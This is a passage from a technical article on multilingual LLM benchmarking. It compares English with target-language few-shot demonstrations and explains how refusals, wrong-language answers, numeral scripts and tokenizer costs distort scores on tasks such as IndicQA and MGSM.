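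Models that follow instructions well seem to learn mainly the form of the answer from the examples. Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the demonstrations with random ones. On the reading test XQuAD, this lowered the score of the base version of Llama 2 by about 27 points and that of GPT-4 by about 10. When they added clear directions about the answer format to the template, GPT-4 did just as well with random answers (79.8) as with correct ones (79.3). A better instruction may therefore improve scores on IndicQA as much as more examples or a different pivot language would.

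These experiments used demonstrations in the target language, and all five models are now old. Philippy and colleagues nevertheless relied on these experiments when they chose four examples for their own tests. Other numbers of examples are defensible. Kaneko and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 and got the best results with 8. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (2025) reports that adding more similar examples did not consistently improve topic classification across languages.

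Four demonstrations are a reasonable default for reading tests and classification, with the same number for every language. Translation can benefit from many more. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that earlier work found strong gains from prompts with up to hundreds of examples, including for low-resource languages, though scores did not always rise as the prompt grew. Four translated sentences may show the format, but they provide few words of a language the model handles poorly.

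## Running the test and scoring the answers

Once the prompt is settled, the evaluator runs it on every test question, and a program compares each output with the reference answer. A model can lose marks at this stage even if it interpreted the question correctly.

Ahuja and colleagues scored IndicQA in MEGA with two measures from SQuAD. Exact match is 1 if the answer is the same as the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the model's words are in the reference, and how many of the reference's words are in the model's answer. SQuAD's scoring program deletes English punctuation before comparing the texts but leaves the Hindi full stop (।) in place. For the Konark question, where the reference is नरसिंहदेव प्रथम, some possible answers would score as follows:

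| Model's answer | Exact match | F1 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| नरसिंहदेव प्रथम | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| नरसिंहदेव प्रथम। | 0 | 0.50 | The Hindi full stop makes the last word different |
| राजा नरसिंहदेव प्रथम ने | 0 | 0.67 | The model copied a neighbouring word on each side |
| Narasimhadeva I | 0 | 0 | The model answered in English |
| I'm sorry, I don't understand this language. | 0 | 0 | The model refused |
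| unanswerable | 0 | 0 | The model did not find the answer |

Only the last of these suggests that the model failed to understand the passage. The refusal might also be a sign of that, but a different prompt could have prevented it.

### Refusals

GPT-3.5-Turbo's refusals in Quechua and Haitian Creole lowered its scores because Ahuja and colleagues let the model write anything and compared the output with the expected label, so every refusal counted as a wrong answer. On a two-option test like XCOPA, a model that refuses 20% of the questions scores about 10 points lower than one that guesses on them. The refusals almost disappeared when the model was given demonstrations in the target language.

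Refusals seem to be rarer in newer models. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026) tested eight models that read both images and text, including GPT-4o, on 980 science and mathematics questions in English and six Indian languages. In every language, at most 2.45% of a model's responses contained an English refusal phrase such as "I don't". But searching for English phrases misses refusals in Hindi or Tamil, which may have been common because the instructions were in the language of the question. The strongest systems on Global PIQA scored too high to have refused many questions.

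A refusal can also raise a score. If the scoring program treats replies like "I cannot answer this" as "unanswerable", a model that refuses every question would score about 29%, the share of IndicQA's questions without an answer. Refusals should therefore be scored separately from "unanswerable".

### Answers in the wrong language

Researchers call it language confusion when a model answers in a language other than the one the user wants. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured it with the line-level pass rate. They split each response into lines and ran a program that identifies the language of each one. If $R$ is the set of all responses and $E_L$ the set with at least one line in the wrong language, the rate is

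$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}.$$

A response with nine Hindi lines and one English line fails. A second measure, the word-level pass rate, checks for stray foreign words in the responses that passed the first.

The best models tested passed about 99% of the time when the whole prompt was in the target language, and 90–95% of the time when an English instruction asked for a response in another language.

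Adding one demonstration from another language lowered the pass rate of Cohere's Command R model from 98.6% to 68.3% when the rest of the prompt was in the target language. When an English instruction asked for an answer in another language, one demonstration raised the rate from 68.1% to 82.9%. The base version of the model gained far more in this second setting, from 1.1% without demonstrations to 95.0% with five.

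In that second setting, the demonstrations had the same form as the test item, so they could show the model that it should answer in the requested language. The demonstrations in the Konark prompt cannot do this, because their passages and answers are all in English. An evaluator could replace one of them with a Telugu passage, question and answer to show the model that it should answer in the language of the passage.

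Marchisio and colleagues also found that random sampling makes stray words more likely. Command R's word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, to 86.5% at temperature 1. Temperature 0 is therefore the safer setting for a test.

Philippy and colleagues repeated the line-level test with four demonstrations in each of 15 languages, using the same small models as in their accuracy experiments. The models showed more confusion when the target language used a non-Latin script. However, demonstrations in those languages caused less confusion in other languages. Neither linguistic similarity nor closeness inside the model predicted the confusion (all correlations were below 0.3), and the amount of web text in a language was not strongly linked to it either.

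The finding about demonstration languages may come partly from the averaging, as with their donor scores. It also fits poorly with another of their results, a correlation of 0.63 between the confusion a language causes and the confusion that affects it. It is too early to choose a pivot language on this basis.

Large models still produce some text in the wrong script. On the translation benchmark FLORES-NO-LATIN, *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found unwanted Latin letters in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses, 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's and 5.07% of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3's. An error rate of half a percent hardly affects a score, but 5% could change which of two models ranks higher.

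The line-level pass rate does not work on IndicQA. Language identification is unreliable on short texts, so both studies applied it only to sequences of more than four words, and most IndicQA answers have at most five. Checking the script is simpler. If an answer to a Hindi question contains letters but none in Devanagari, it is probably in the wrong language, unless it is the set response "unanswerable". This check cannot tell Hindi from Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari.

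### Separate scores for meaning, language and format

A single accuracy figure does not show whether a model misread the passage or answered in English. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTM-Bench, a benchmark that can distinguish these errors. It varies the languages of the instruction, the content (the text to work on) and the response independently. Each can be in English, Spanish or Chinese, which gives 27 combinations.

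The benchmark has 90 short items of three kinds. Some ask what an author really thinks beneath ironic praise. Some ask for the final value after several changes, such as a deadline that has moved twice. The rest ask for a sentence about an update, such as a workshop that moves from Room 401 to Room 327. Every item in every combination makes 2,430 questions per model. Zhan and colleagues gave no demonstrations to the 20 models they tested, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-Max.

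Each answer gets a 1 or a 0 for meaning, for language and for format, such as "one sentence" or "only the value". Joint success is the product:

$$\text{joint success} = \text{meaning} \times \text{language} \times \text{format}.$$

An answer succeeds only if it passes the checks for meaning, language and format. The models averaged 89.3% on meaning, 90.5% on language and 88.0% on format, but only 74.5% on all three together. This joint success rate ranged from 53.7% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 84.0% for Qwen3-Max. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest score for meaning (93.8%) but came eighth overall, partly because its format score was 86.9%.

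The response language mattered most:

| Response language | Meaning | Language | Format | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.2 | 96.5 | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Spanish | 88.5 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 71.1 |
| Chinese | 85.1 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 70.6 |

Joint success differed by 11.3 points between the best and worst response languages, compared with 2.9 points for the language of the content and 1.8 for the language of the instruction. The 95% interval for the response-language difference (8.3 to 15.6 points) does not overlap with the other two.

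Zero-shot cross-lingual prompting on IndicQA pairs an English instruction with a Hindi passage and a Hindi answer. In MTM-Bench, combinations where only the instruction language differed averaged 79.5%, compared with 82.9% when all three languages were the same and 69.4% when only the response language differed. Asking for English answers about Hindi text is therefore riskier than asking for Hindi answers.

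The items that ask for a final value are closest to IndicQA. Models usually gave these answers in the right language (94.8%) but followed the format rule less often (79.6%), sometimes adding an explanation, for example. English and Chinese responses had almost the same joint success, 74.3% and 74.6%, because most answers were numbers, times or names.

The scoring rules account for some of the differences. A Chinese response containing "Room 327" fails the language check, while one containing only "327" passes. Zhan and colleagues rescored some of the update sentences with a rule that allowed a few foreign words. Joint success rose from 55.0% to 63.7% for Spanish responses but only from 52.5% to 52.7% for Chinese ones.

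Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, judged the meaning of answers for two of the three kinds of item. Replacing it with GPT-4.1 changed 2,393 of 32,400 verdicts, mostly from wrong to right, and reduced the effect of the response language to 9.0 points, but hardly changed the ranking of models. People who checked 300 routine answers disagreed with at least one automatic verdict on 7.3% of them, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

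MTM-Bench covers three languages that have a great deal of text available, and no native Spanish speaker checked its Spanish. It does not show how large the effects are in Hindi or Odia, or how English demonstrations would change them. However, an evaluator can easily adopt its practice of scoring separately, and can use the script check to get a rough language score for IndicQA.

### Labels and numerals

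English label words can cause mistakes even when the model understands the task. *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing* (2025) shows models translating the label "importance" into Chinese or Russian when the correct label was the English word. The evaluator can also accept translated labels, but has to list them in advance. *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly accepts both "Answer:" and the Swahili "Jibu:" as the heading before the answer.

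Number formats are a less obvious source of error. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined why strong models seemed to do worse on MGSM's mathematics problems in some languages. A widely used scoring program took the last number after a fixed phrase such as "Answer" and treated every full stop as a decimal point. In French, 2.000 can mean two thousand, but the program deleted the trailing zeros and recorded 2. A more flexible program raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0% on the same answers.

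The effect was larger in Bengali. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the program failed to match to the reference numbers. Converting the numerals raised its score from 45.2% to 86.4%. Correcting mistranslated questions as well raised it to 91.2%, but correcting only the questions gave 44.0%.

A scoring program can mark a correct number wrong because it is written in another script's digits. In Python, the usual search pattern for digits also matches Devanagari and Bengali ones, so the program finds १८ or ১৮ but treats it as different from 18. Counting unreadable answers may not reveal this error, because the program did find a number. The program should convert these digits, and the full-width digits that appear in some East Asian text, to 0–9 before comparing answers.

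The following function does this and also removes the Hindi full stop. It should process both the model's answer and the reference.

```python
import unicodedata

def clean(text):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text)
    text = "".join(str(unicodedata.decimal(c)) if c.isdecimal() else c
                   for c in text)
    return text.strip(" \n\"'*.:।")
```

It does not handle decimal and thousands separators, which need a rule for each language. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) has such rules and treats the full stop as a thousands separator in nine of its 16 languages, including German, Danish and Portuguese.

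### Unreadable answers

If the program finds no letter or number in an answer, most evaluators mark the answer wrong. The share of such answers can vary widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching failed on 94.1% of the answers that the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model gave to MMLU exam questions, but on 1.2% of those from the 9-billion-parameter version.

The share of responses in which a program finds no answer can also vary between languages for one model. Swastik R's program looked for a Latin letter from A to D and did not recognise option letters in Indian scripts. It found no answer in 9.1% of Aya-Vision-8B's English responses, 15.5% of its Hindi responses and 50.9% of its Tamil responses. For GPT-4o, the rate stayed between 5.7% and 8.1% in all seven languages.

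Two simple corrections show how much of a gap might come from unreadable answers. Write $a$ for the accuracy when they count as wrong, $u$ for their share and $p$ for the accuracy of guessing. Then

$$a_{\text{readable}} = \frac{a}{1-u}, \qquad a_{\text{guess}} = a + u\,p.$$

Accuracy can also be computed on readable answers only, or by giving each unreadable answer the credit a guess would earn. Aya-Vision-8B's accuracy was 42.0% in English and 14.9% in Tamil, a gap of 27 points. On readable answers only, the figures are 46.2% and 30.3%, a gap of 16 points. With credit for guessing (28.4% per unreadable answer in this test), the gap is 15 points.

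Neither figure is the model's true accuracy. Answers may be unreadable more often on questions the model finds hard, so dropping them can overstate its accuracy. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) drops them, but only after people had checked the program on 500 responses and found that it read 98.7% of them. With half of the Tamil answers missing, accuracy on the rest is a much less reliable estimate.

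A better remedy is to extract answers from more of the responses. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses fixed patterns first, then has a small language model extract the answers the patterns miss. That model may also read Tamil poorly, so a person should check some of its output. *Cross-Lingual Optimization* instead lets the tested model try again up to three times. This gives extra chances to models that ignore the format, and at temperature 0 a second attempt would usually be identical.

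### Prompt length

A model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, and some scripts need many more of them than others. In 2023, Ahuja and colleagues found that OpenAI's tokenizers used about ten tokens per word in Malayalam and Tamil. Their question-answering prompts often exceeded text-davinci-003's limit of 4,096 tokens, so they cut the passages in the demonstrations down to the sentence that contained the answer. For the test question, they used a search program to pick the most relevant piece of the passage.

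Text-davinci-003 did not have room for the whole passage, so a search picked a piece of it to include in the prompt. This could cause wrong answers, because the model could not answer if the search picked the wrong piece. Ahuja and colleagues attribute text-davinci-003's much worse results on question answering, especially IndicQA, to poor retrieval in low-resource languages. They compared it with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had room for the whole passage.

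Newer tokenizers have reduced the problem for most large Indian languages. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 parallel sentences and divided each language's total by the English total:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
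| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 4.41 | 1.62 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages. DeepSeek's V4 models split ordinary text exactly as V3 does, so the V3 column also applies to them. Claude and Gemini are missing because Anthropic and Google do not publish their tokenizers. Some widely used open models remain inefficient. Qwen2.5 needs 9.4 tokens per Tamil word, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), compared with about 1.6 for a tokenizer made for Tamil.

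English demonstrations keep the prompt short because only the test item needs the extra tokens of the target language. Suppose four demonstrations take 1,200 tokens in English and the test item would take 300. On GPT-5, an Odia item with English demonstrations needs about 2,700 tokens, and the same prompt entirely in Odia needs about 7,500. At GPT-5's price of $1.25 per million input tokens, 2,000 questions cost about $7 with English demonstrations and $19 with Odia ones. Space therefore no longer limits the number of demonstrations for most models, and cost matters mainly when an evaluator runs many models, templates and languages.

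Output limits can still lower scores. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, 1,536 tokens of Kannada hold about as much content as 220 tokens of English. When Swastik R asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step within a 1,536-token limit, the share of unreadable answers fell from 6.6% to 0.5% in English but rose from 16.5% to 33.6% in Kannada. Some of the unreadable Kannada answers may have been cut off. The limit should be high enough for the language that needs the most tokens.

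### A checking routine

Most of these errors are visible without knowing the correct answer, so an evaluator can look for them without a development set.

1. Before the test, try the prompt on about 30 passages in each target language from outside the test set, with simple questions that a speaker or a language model has written. Check for refusals, English answers and added explanations. If a fault affects 10% of answers, it has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30.
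2. Save every raw output from the real run, together with the reason the model stopped. A change to the scoring program then doesn't require running the model again.
3. Read another 30 outputs for each model and language, mostly ones that scored zero. Someone who doesn't read Hindi can still spot a refusal, a reply in Latin letters or a sentence that breaks off. On IndicQA, a program can also check whether the answer appears word for word in the passage.
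4. If the scoring program is at fault, correct it for every language and model and rescore the saved outputs. If the prompt is at fault, report the problem and leave the prompt unchanged, so as not to tune it on the test questions.
5. For each language, report the share of refusals, answers in the wrong language and unreadable answers next to the score.
6. Report the score from the original strict program and from a more lenient one. For IndicQA, the lenient program can use the cleaning function and accept an answer with one extra word on either side. If a language gains far more than the others, read more of its outputs before drawing conclusions about the model.

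## Comparing the result with few-shot prompting in the target language

When a model is tested on IndicQA's Hindi questions with English demonstrations, the shortfall of zero-shot cross-lingual prompting is how much better the model would have done with Hindi demonstrations. Measuring this on IndicQA would mean using some of its questions as examples instead of for testing, so most of the evidence comes from datasets that have examples in every language.

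MEGA (Ahuja et al., 2023), one of the early comparisons, tested English and target-language demonstrations on text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both long since superseded. English demonstrations often did about as well as target-language ones with text-davinci-003 but did worse with GPT-3.5-Turbo, especially on tasks such as XCOPA, where the model often refused to answer in Quechua and Haitian Creole. To save money, Ahuja and colleagues ran GPT-4 almost entirely with target-language demonstrations, so MEGA does not show whether a stronger model would have closed the gap.

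### Four kinds of demonstrations

In *Blessing of Multilinguality*, Tu, Xue and Shi ran a more controlled comparison on six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The three tasks were MGSM, XCOPA and XL-WiC. In XL-WiC, the model must determine whether a marked word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "get" in a sentence about getting something at a toy store and in one about not getting someone's name.

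Every prompt had an English instruction and six demonstrations, which came in four kinds:

- In the English mode, all six are in English. This is zero-shot cross-lingual prompting.
- In the single-language modes, all six are in one other well-resourced language. Chinese served on all three tasks, French and Japanese on MGSM and XL-WiC, and Italian on XCOPA.
- In the mixed mode, each demonstration is in a randomly chosen well-resourced language.
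- In the native mode, all six are in the language of the test question. MEGA calls this "monolingual" prompting, a word that Tu and colleagues use for the single-language modes.

MGSM and XCOPA contain the same items translated into each language, so a given test question came with the same six demonstrations in every mode, and only their language varied. XL-WiC has different sentences in each language, so the comparison is looser there. The worked solutions in the MGSM demonstrations stayed in English in every mode, so a native Thai prompt contained Thai questions with English reasoning.

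### How large the shortfall is

The table gives the average accuracy on the low-resource languages of each task for four of the eight models.

| Model | Task | English | Mixed | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MGSM | 57.1 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| | XCOPA | 55.9 | 66.1 | 71.6 |
| | XL-WiC | 44.4 | 57.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | MGSM | 43.7 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| | XCOPA | 62.3 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| | XL-WiC | 48.5 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
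| GPT-3.5-Turbo | MGSM | 44.2 | 51.0 | 54.9 |
| | XCOPA | 63.4 | 62.7 | 67.2 |
| | XL-WiC | 53.7 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MGSM | 85.8 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| | XCOPA | 81.7 | 83.1 | 86.0 |
| | XL-WiC | 56.4 | 65.3 | 71.9 |

Across all eight models and three tasks, mixed demonstrations beat English ones in 18 of 24 cases. They also beat Chinese ones, the best single language, in 14 of 21. Tu and colleagues write that native demonstrations beat mixed ones in 22 of 24 cases, but their full results show native ahead in all 24. Native demonstrations beat English ones in 22 cases, so the paper seems to give that count for the wrong comparison.

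The shortfall depends heavily on the model. On MGSM it was 11.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5 7B, while Llama 3 8B did two points better with English demonstrations than with native ones. The shortfall was generally smaller in well-resourced languages, where it ranged from 0 to 6.4 points for the six open models on MGSM and XCOPA.

Kirtane and Huang's 2026 paper partly repeats the experiment, because they needed English, mixed and target-language scores as reference points for their steering method. Target-language demonstrations beat English ones in eight of nine combinations of model and task. On MGSM, the gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.3 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.2 for Qwen2.5 14B. On a second set of arithmetic problems, the gaps were 4.2, 2.5 and 0.9 points, in the same order. On XNLI, the gap was 3.7 points for both Llama and Qwen2.5 14B, while Qwen2.5 7B did slightly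 better with English demonstrations.

The two papers disagree about individual languages. Tu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 63.6% of the Spanish MGSM problems with six English demonstrations and 81.2% with six Spanish ones. Kirtane and Huang, using the same model and number of demonstrations, got 77.4% and 78.6%. They scored only 84 questions per language, so their results could be quite noisy. Still, the shortfall from using English demonstrations was 17.6 points in one experiment and about one point in the other, which suggests that a single experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate for one language.

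### Testing whether a difference is real

Tu and colleagues checked their differences with McNemar's test, which suits any comparison of two prompts on the same questions. Like the sample-size formula for comparing templates, it uses only the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the English prompt gets right and $c$ the number that only the other prompt gets right. If the prompts were equally good, $b$ and $c$ would differ only by chance, like heads and tails. The test statistic is

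$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

The 1 in the numerator is a small correction for working with whole numbers. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

MGSM has 250 questions in each of four low-resource languages, or 1,000 in all. For Llama 3.1 8B the counts were:

| | Native right | Native wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English right | 502 | 69 |
| English wrong | 183 | 246 |

Here $b$ is 69 and $c$ is 183, so $\chi^2 = (114-1)^2/252 \approx 50.7$. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in a trillion experiments. The difference between $b$ and $c$, divided by 1,000, is the 11.4-point shortfall. For GPT-4o-mini, only the English prompt was right on 45 questions and only the native prompt was right on 39, so $\chi^2$ is 0.3, which is far from significant.

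The test treats the 1,000 answers as independent, but they come from 250 problems, each posed in four languages, and a problem that is hard in Bengali is likely to be hard in Thai. The true p-values are therefore somewhat larger than the calculated ones. This makes no difference at 50.7, but it could matter for Aya Expanse on MGSM, where a shortfall of 3.2 points was just significant (p = 0.03), particularly since the paper contains dozens of such tests.

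An evaluator can run McNemar's test on IndicQA's exact-match scores but not on F1, which gives partial credit.

### What English demonstrations leave out

Some of the shortfall has little to do with understanding the question. In XL-WiC the answer is "Yes" or "No" in English whatever the language of the sentences, and guessing would be right about half the time. With English demonstrations, Qwen2 7B scored 0.8% on the Chinese questions and 1.3% on the Japanese ones, and GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4% and 4.1%. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain scores this far below chance, especially for Qwen2 in Chinese, since a Chinese company developed it. Most likely, the models answered in Chinese or Japanese and the scoring program looked for the English words. Unlike English demonstrations, native ones show questions in the target language followed by the English answer.

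XCOPA shows the same pattern in Quechua, where Llama 3 8B scored 7.6% with English demonstrations and 50.4% with Quechua ones. Guessing would score about 50% on this two-option test, so the 43-point gain seems to mean that the model began to give readable answers, not that it understood Quechua. For Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out Quechua and Haitian Creole cuts the average XCOPA shortfall from 15.7 points to 8.8.

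The experiment with unrelated sentences before the English demonstrations supports the same conclusion. Sentences in a single foreign language usually helped a little. Tu and colleagues found that sentences in a mixture of languages, all taken from translated Wikipedia text, beat English sentences in 16 of 18 cases, nine of them significantly.

A sentence about a footballer's move to Barcelona cannot teach a model to judge cause and effect. The gains were also largest where English demonstrations had worked least well. For Llama 3 8B, mixed-language sentences raised the XCOPA average from 48.4% to 61.1% but barely changed MGSM (61.0% and 60.5%). For Qwen2.5 7B, no task changed by more than a point. Plausibly, the foreign sentences accustom the model to a prompt that changes language while the form of the answer stays fixed. Tu and colleagues did not test this directly, for example by counting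 the unreadable answers in each condition.

Irrelevant sentences in several languages do not account for the whole benefit of mixed demonstrations. When every prompt contained such sentences, mixed demonstrations still did better than English ones in 11 of 18 cases.

To look for an explanation inside the models, Tu and colleagues also recorded which internal units were most often active in each mode. They measured the overlap between two modes as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama 3.1 8B, the native mode overlapped 79% with the mixed mode and 62% with the English mode, which fits the scores. But it overlapped only 61% with the Chinese mode, although Chinese demonstrations gave better results than English ones for this model on all three tasks. Overlap therefore does not track accuracy closely enough to explain it.

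Machine translation recovered most of the shortfall. When Tu and colleagues translated the English demonstrations with Google's translation service, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.6% on low-resource MGSM and 70.5% on XCOPA, compared with 68.5% and 71.6% with native demonstrations. Results for Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral NeMo 12B were similar, and the translated demonstrations scored at most 2.5 points lower. For these tasks, little matters in a demonstration beyond its form, and the answers are numbers, which translation doesn't change. The finding is encouraging for multiple-choice tests but less informative about IndicQA, where the translated answer must also appear in the translated passage.

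### Why a 2026 study seems to disagree

Tu and colleagues found that native demonstrations beat English ones in 22 of 24 cases, while Philippy and colleagues found that the target language was the best source of demonstrations in only about 24% of cases. These findings are mostly compatible, because Philippy and colleagues counted how often native demonstrations beat those in every other language, with 7 to 18 languages compared. If native demonstrations beat those in any one other language 87% of the time, and the results were independent, they would beat all of ten other languages only about 25% of the time ($0.87^{10} \approx 0.25$). The results are not independent, since all ten comparisons share the same native score, but the example shows how a language can be a good choice and still rarely be the best one.

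Neither ranks nor averaged z-scores show how many points an evaluator would lose by using English.

The prompts also differed, and this probably matters more than either of these differences. Philippy and colleagues wrote the fixed wording in English for every language and started the model's reply for it with phrases such as "The correct answer is:". Tu and colleagues wrote the headings and question wording in the language of each example and let the model write freely. Starting the reply in the right form makes refusals and a "Yes" in the wrong language unlikely, and those failures account for much of the native advantage on XCOPA and XL-WiC.

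On MGSM, Philippy and colleagues told the models to give the final answer without calculations, whereas Tu and colleagues used worked solutions. Models with at most 4 billion parameters are unlikely to solve many word problems without showing calculations, and when all the scores are low, the ranking of the languages is largely noise.

Model size could also have a real effect, since very small models may know the low-resource target languages so poorly that examples in them help less. The two studies can't settle this, because no model appears in both.

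The two results are compatible. Native demonstrations are usually a better choice than English ones for models of 7 to 12 billion parameters that generate free-form answers, but they may not give the highest score a model could reach.

### Prompts with no demonstrations

English demonstrations should also be compared with no demonstrations. The widest study of the effect of adding demonstrations is *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues, 2025). It tested 14 models from the XGLM, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families, with 560 million to 7.5 billion parameters, on topic classification in 204 languages and on translation into English from 203.

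The study's "two-shot" setting uses two translated sentence pairs for translation but two examples for each of the seven topics for classification, or 14 demonstrations in total, in the language of the test sentence. The study therefore compares target-language demonstrations with no demonstrations and does not test English ones.

Larger models classified topics hardly better than small ones without demonstrations, but with them accuracy rose with size for BLOOM and BLOOMZ, and for XGLM in the languages it had seen in training. Demonstrations lowered the smaller models' scores in four of six comparisons (three model families, each on seen and unseen languages), and the loss was greater in low-resource languages. Apparently, a model must be able to understand the demonstrations to benefit from them.

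The program picked the most probable of the seven topic names, so no model could lose marks for a badly formed answer. Better-formatted answers therefore cannot explain the gains from examples in this test. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that the examples make the model more likely to settle on one of the offered labels.

In translation, two examples lowered the scores of XGLM and BLOOMZ and raised BLOOM's slightly. BLOOMZ had seen part of the translation data during its instruction training, so its scores there are hard to interpret. Two examples may also be too few, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge. Lu and colleagues found that translation from English into ten low-resource languages kept improving as they added examples.

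### Whether current models still gain from demonstrations

All of these models are weaker than the ones most evaluators now test. Studies from 2026 suggest that stronger models often gain little from examples and sometimes perform worse with them.

Demonstrations hurt most clearly on reasoning tasks. In their Southeast Asian benchmark, Han and colleagues found that prompts with three demonstrations gave notably worse results in mathematics and science than prompts with none. They suspect that the models copied the short form of the examples, which gave only the final answer, and skipped the working they would otherwise have done. On question answering and summarization, the demonstrations helped most models considerably, probably by showing the expected format.

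*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura et al., 2026) tested 17 models on original and reworked MGSM problems in nine languages, all without demonstrations. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 97.6% of the original problems in Swahili, so a Swahili demonstration could hardly improve its score. Its score in Twi was 77.8%, which leaves more room for improvement, but a handful of examples is unlikely to supply any vocabulary the model lacks.

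Model size also matters for classification in English. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four demonstrations usually raised GPT-5.2's scores by 1–3%, for example from 86.7 to 88.1 on a news-topic dataset. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 often gained more than 10% but lost about 4% on a question-sorting task. These percentages are relative to the score without demonstrations.

*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) reports a smaller check of five models in English and Chinese. Differences between prompts with and without an example were no larger than the variation from run to run. But the check used only 20 questions, so each was worth 5 percentage points, and only a very large effect could have exceeded that variation.

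None of these studies compares English demonstrations with target-language ones, so they give only indirect evidence of how far the English ones fall short. If target-language examples add almost nothing to a strong model's score, English examples can be only slightly worse, unless they lower the score.

### Tests that need an answer in the target language

In most of these comparisons, the answer was a number, a letter or a fixed label. There is less evidence on tasks like IndicQA, where the answer consists of words from a Hindi passage. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained question-answering systems on questions and answers written by their prompted model. Systems built from examples in English or other foreign languages did almost as well as those built from five examples in the target language.

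That result probably understates the shortfall in an ordinary test. Jiang and colleagues discarded any question-answer pair that a second model judged unsupported by the passage, so many faulty outputs never reached the trained system, whereas an evaluator scoring IndicQA has to count such outputs.

The evaluator can also estimate the shortfall for their own model and template by running TyDiQA's Bengali questions once with English demonstrations and once with Bengali ones. McNemar's test then shows whether the difference is statistically significant. TyDiQA requires the same kind of answer as IndicQA, but its passages cover other subjects, and the estimate may not hold for Hindi. Even so, the estimate is better evidence about the model at hand than a published average for Llama 3.1.

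When no such estimate is available, the table gives expected ranges for the difference, in percentage points, between target-language and English demonstrations.

| Task | Language | Model | Likely shortfall | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replies such as "Yes" or "1", written freely | Low-resource | Open, 7–12 billion parameters | Large: typically about 9, but anywhere from 1 to 36 | *Blessing of Multilinguality* |
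| Fixed replies, written freely | Well-resourced | Open, 7–12 billion parameters | Small (2–6) on XCOPA; up to 25 on XL-WiC, where many replies were probably in the wrong form | *Blessing of Multilinguality* |
| Fixed replies, with the answer begun for the model | Any | Up to 4 billion parameters | Uncertain, probably small; the target language is often not the best source | Philippy and colleagues |
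| Mathematics with worked solutions | Low-resource | Open, 7–14 billion parameters | From none to about 12, depending on the model | *Blessing of Multilinguality*, Kirtane and Huang |
| Mathematics with worked solutions | Any | GPT-4o-mini or stronger | Absent | *Blessing of Multilinguality* |
| Answer copied from a passage | Low-resource | Any | Uncertain; probably small if the instruction fixes the form and language of the answer | Jiang and colleagues |
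| Translation into the target language | Low-resource | Any | Probably large, because the examples supply words as well as a format | Lu and colleagues |
| Answer is a letter, number or label | Any | Strongest models of 2026 | Probably small or absent; examples without reasoning steps may lower the score | Han and colleagues, *TextReasoningBench* |

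## Comparing scores across languages and across models

The loss from English demonstrations matters most when comparing scores. A Hindi score obtained with English demonstrations is a fair record of how a model did with that prompt, but readers usually want to know how far Hindi lags behind English, or which of two models to use for Hindi. The loss varies by language and by model, so it can distort both comparisons.

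### What the prompt holds constant

Using English demonstrations for every language makes scores easier to compare across languages, because each test question follows the same instruction and the same solved examples in the same order. If Tamil scores lower than Bengali, the prompt contained no Tamil examples, so the gap can't be due to a careless translation of the examples or an unlucky selection of Tamil ones.

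The prompt prefix contains the same English examples whatever the language of the question. English questions are therefore tested with monolingual few-shot prompting, while questions in every other language are tested with examples in a foreign language. A chart that puts English next to Bengali and Telugu compares two procedures as well as three languages.

### Splitting the gap to English

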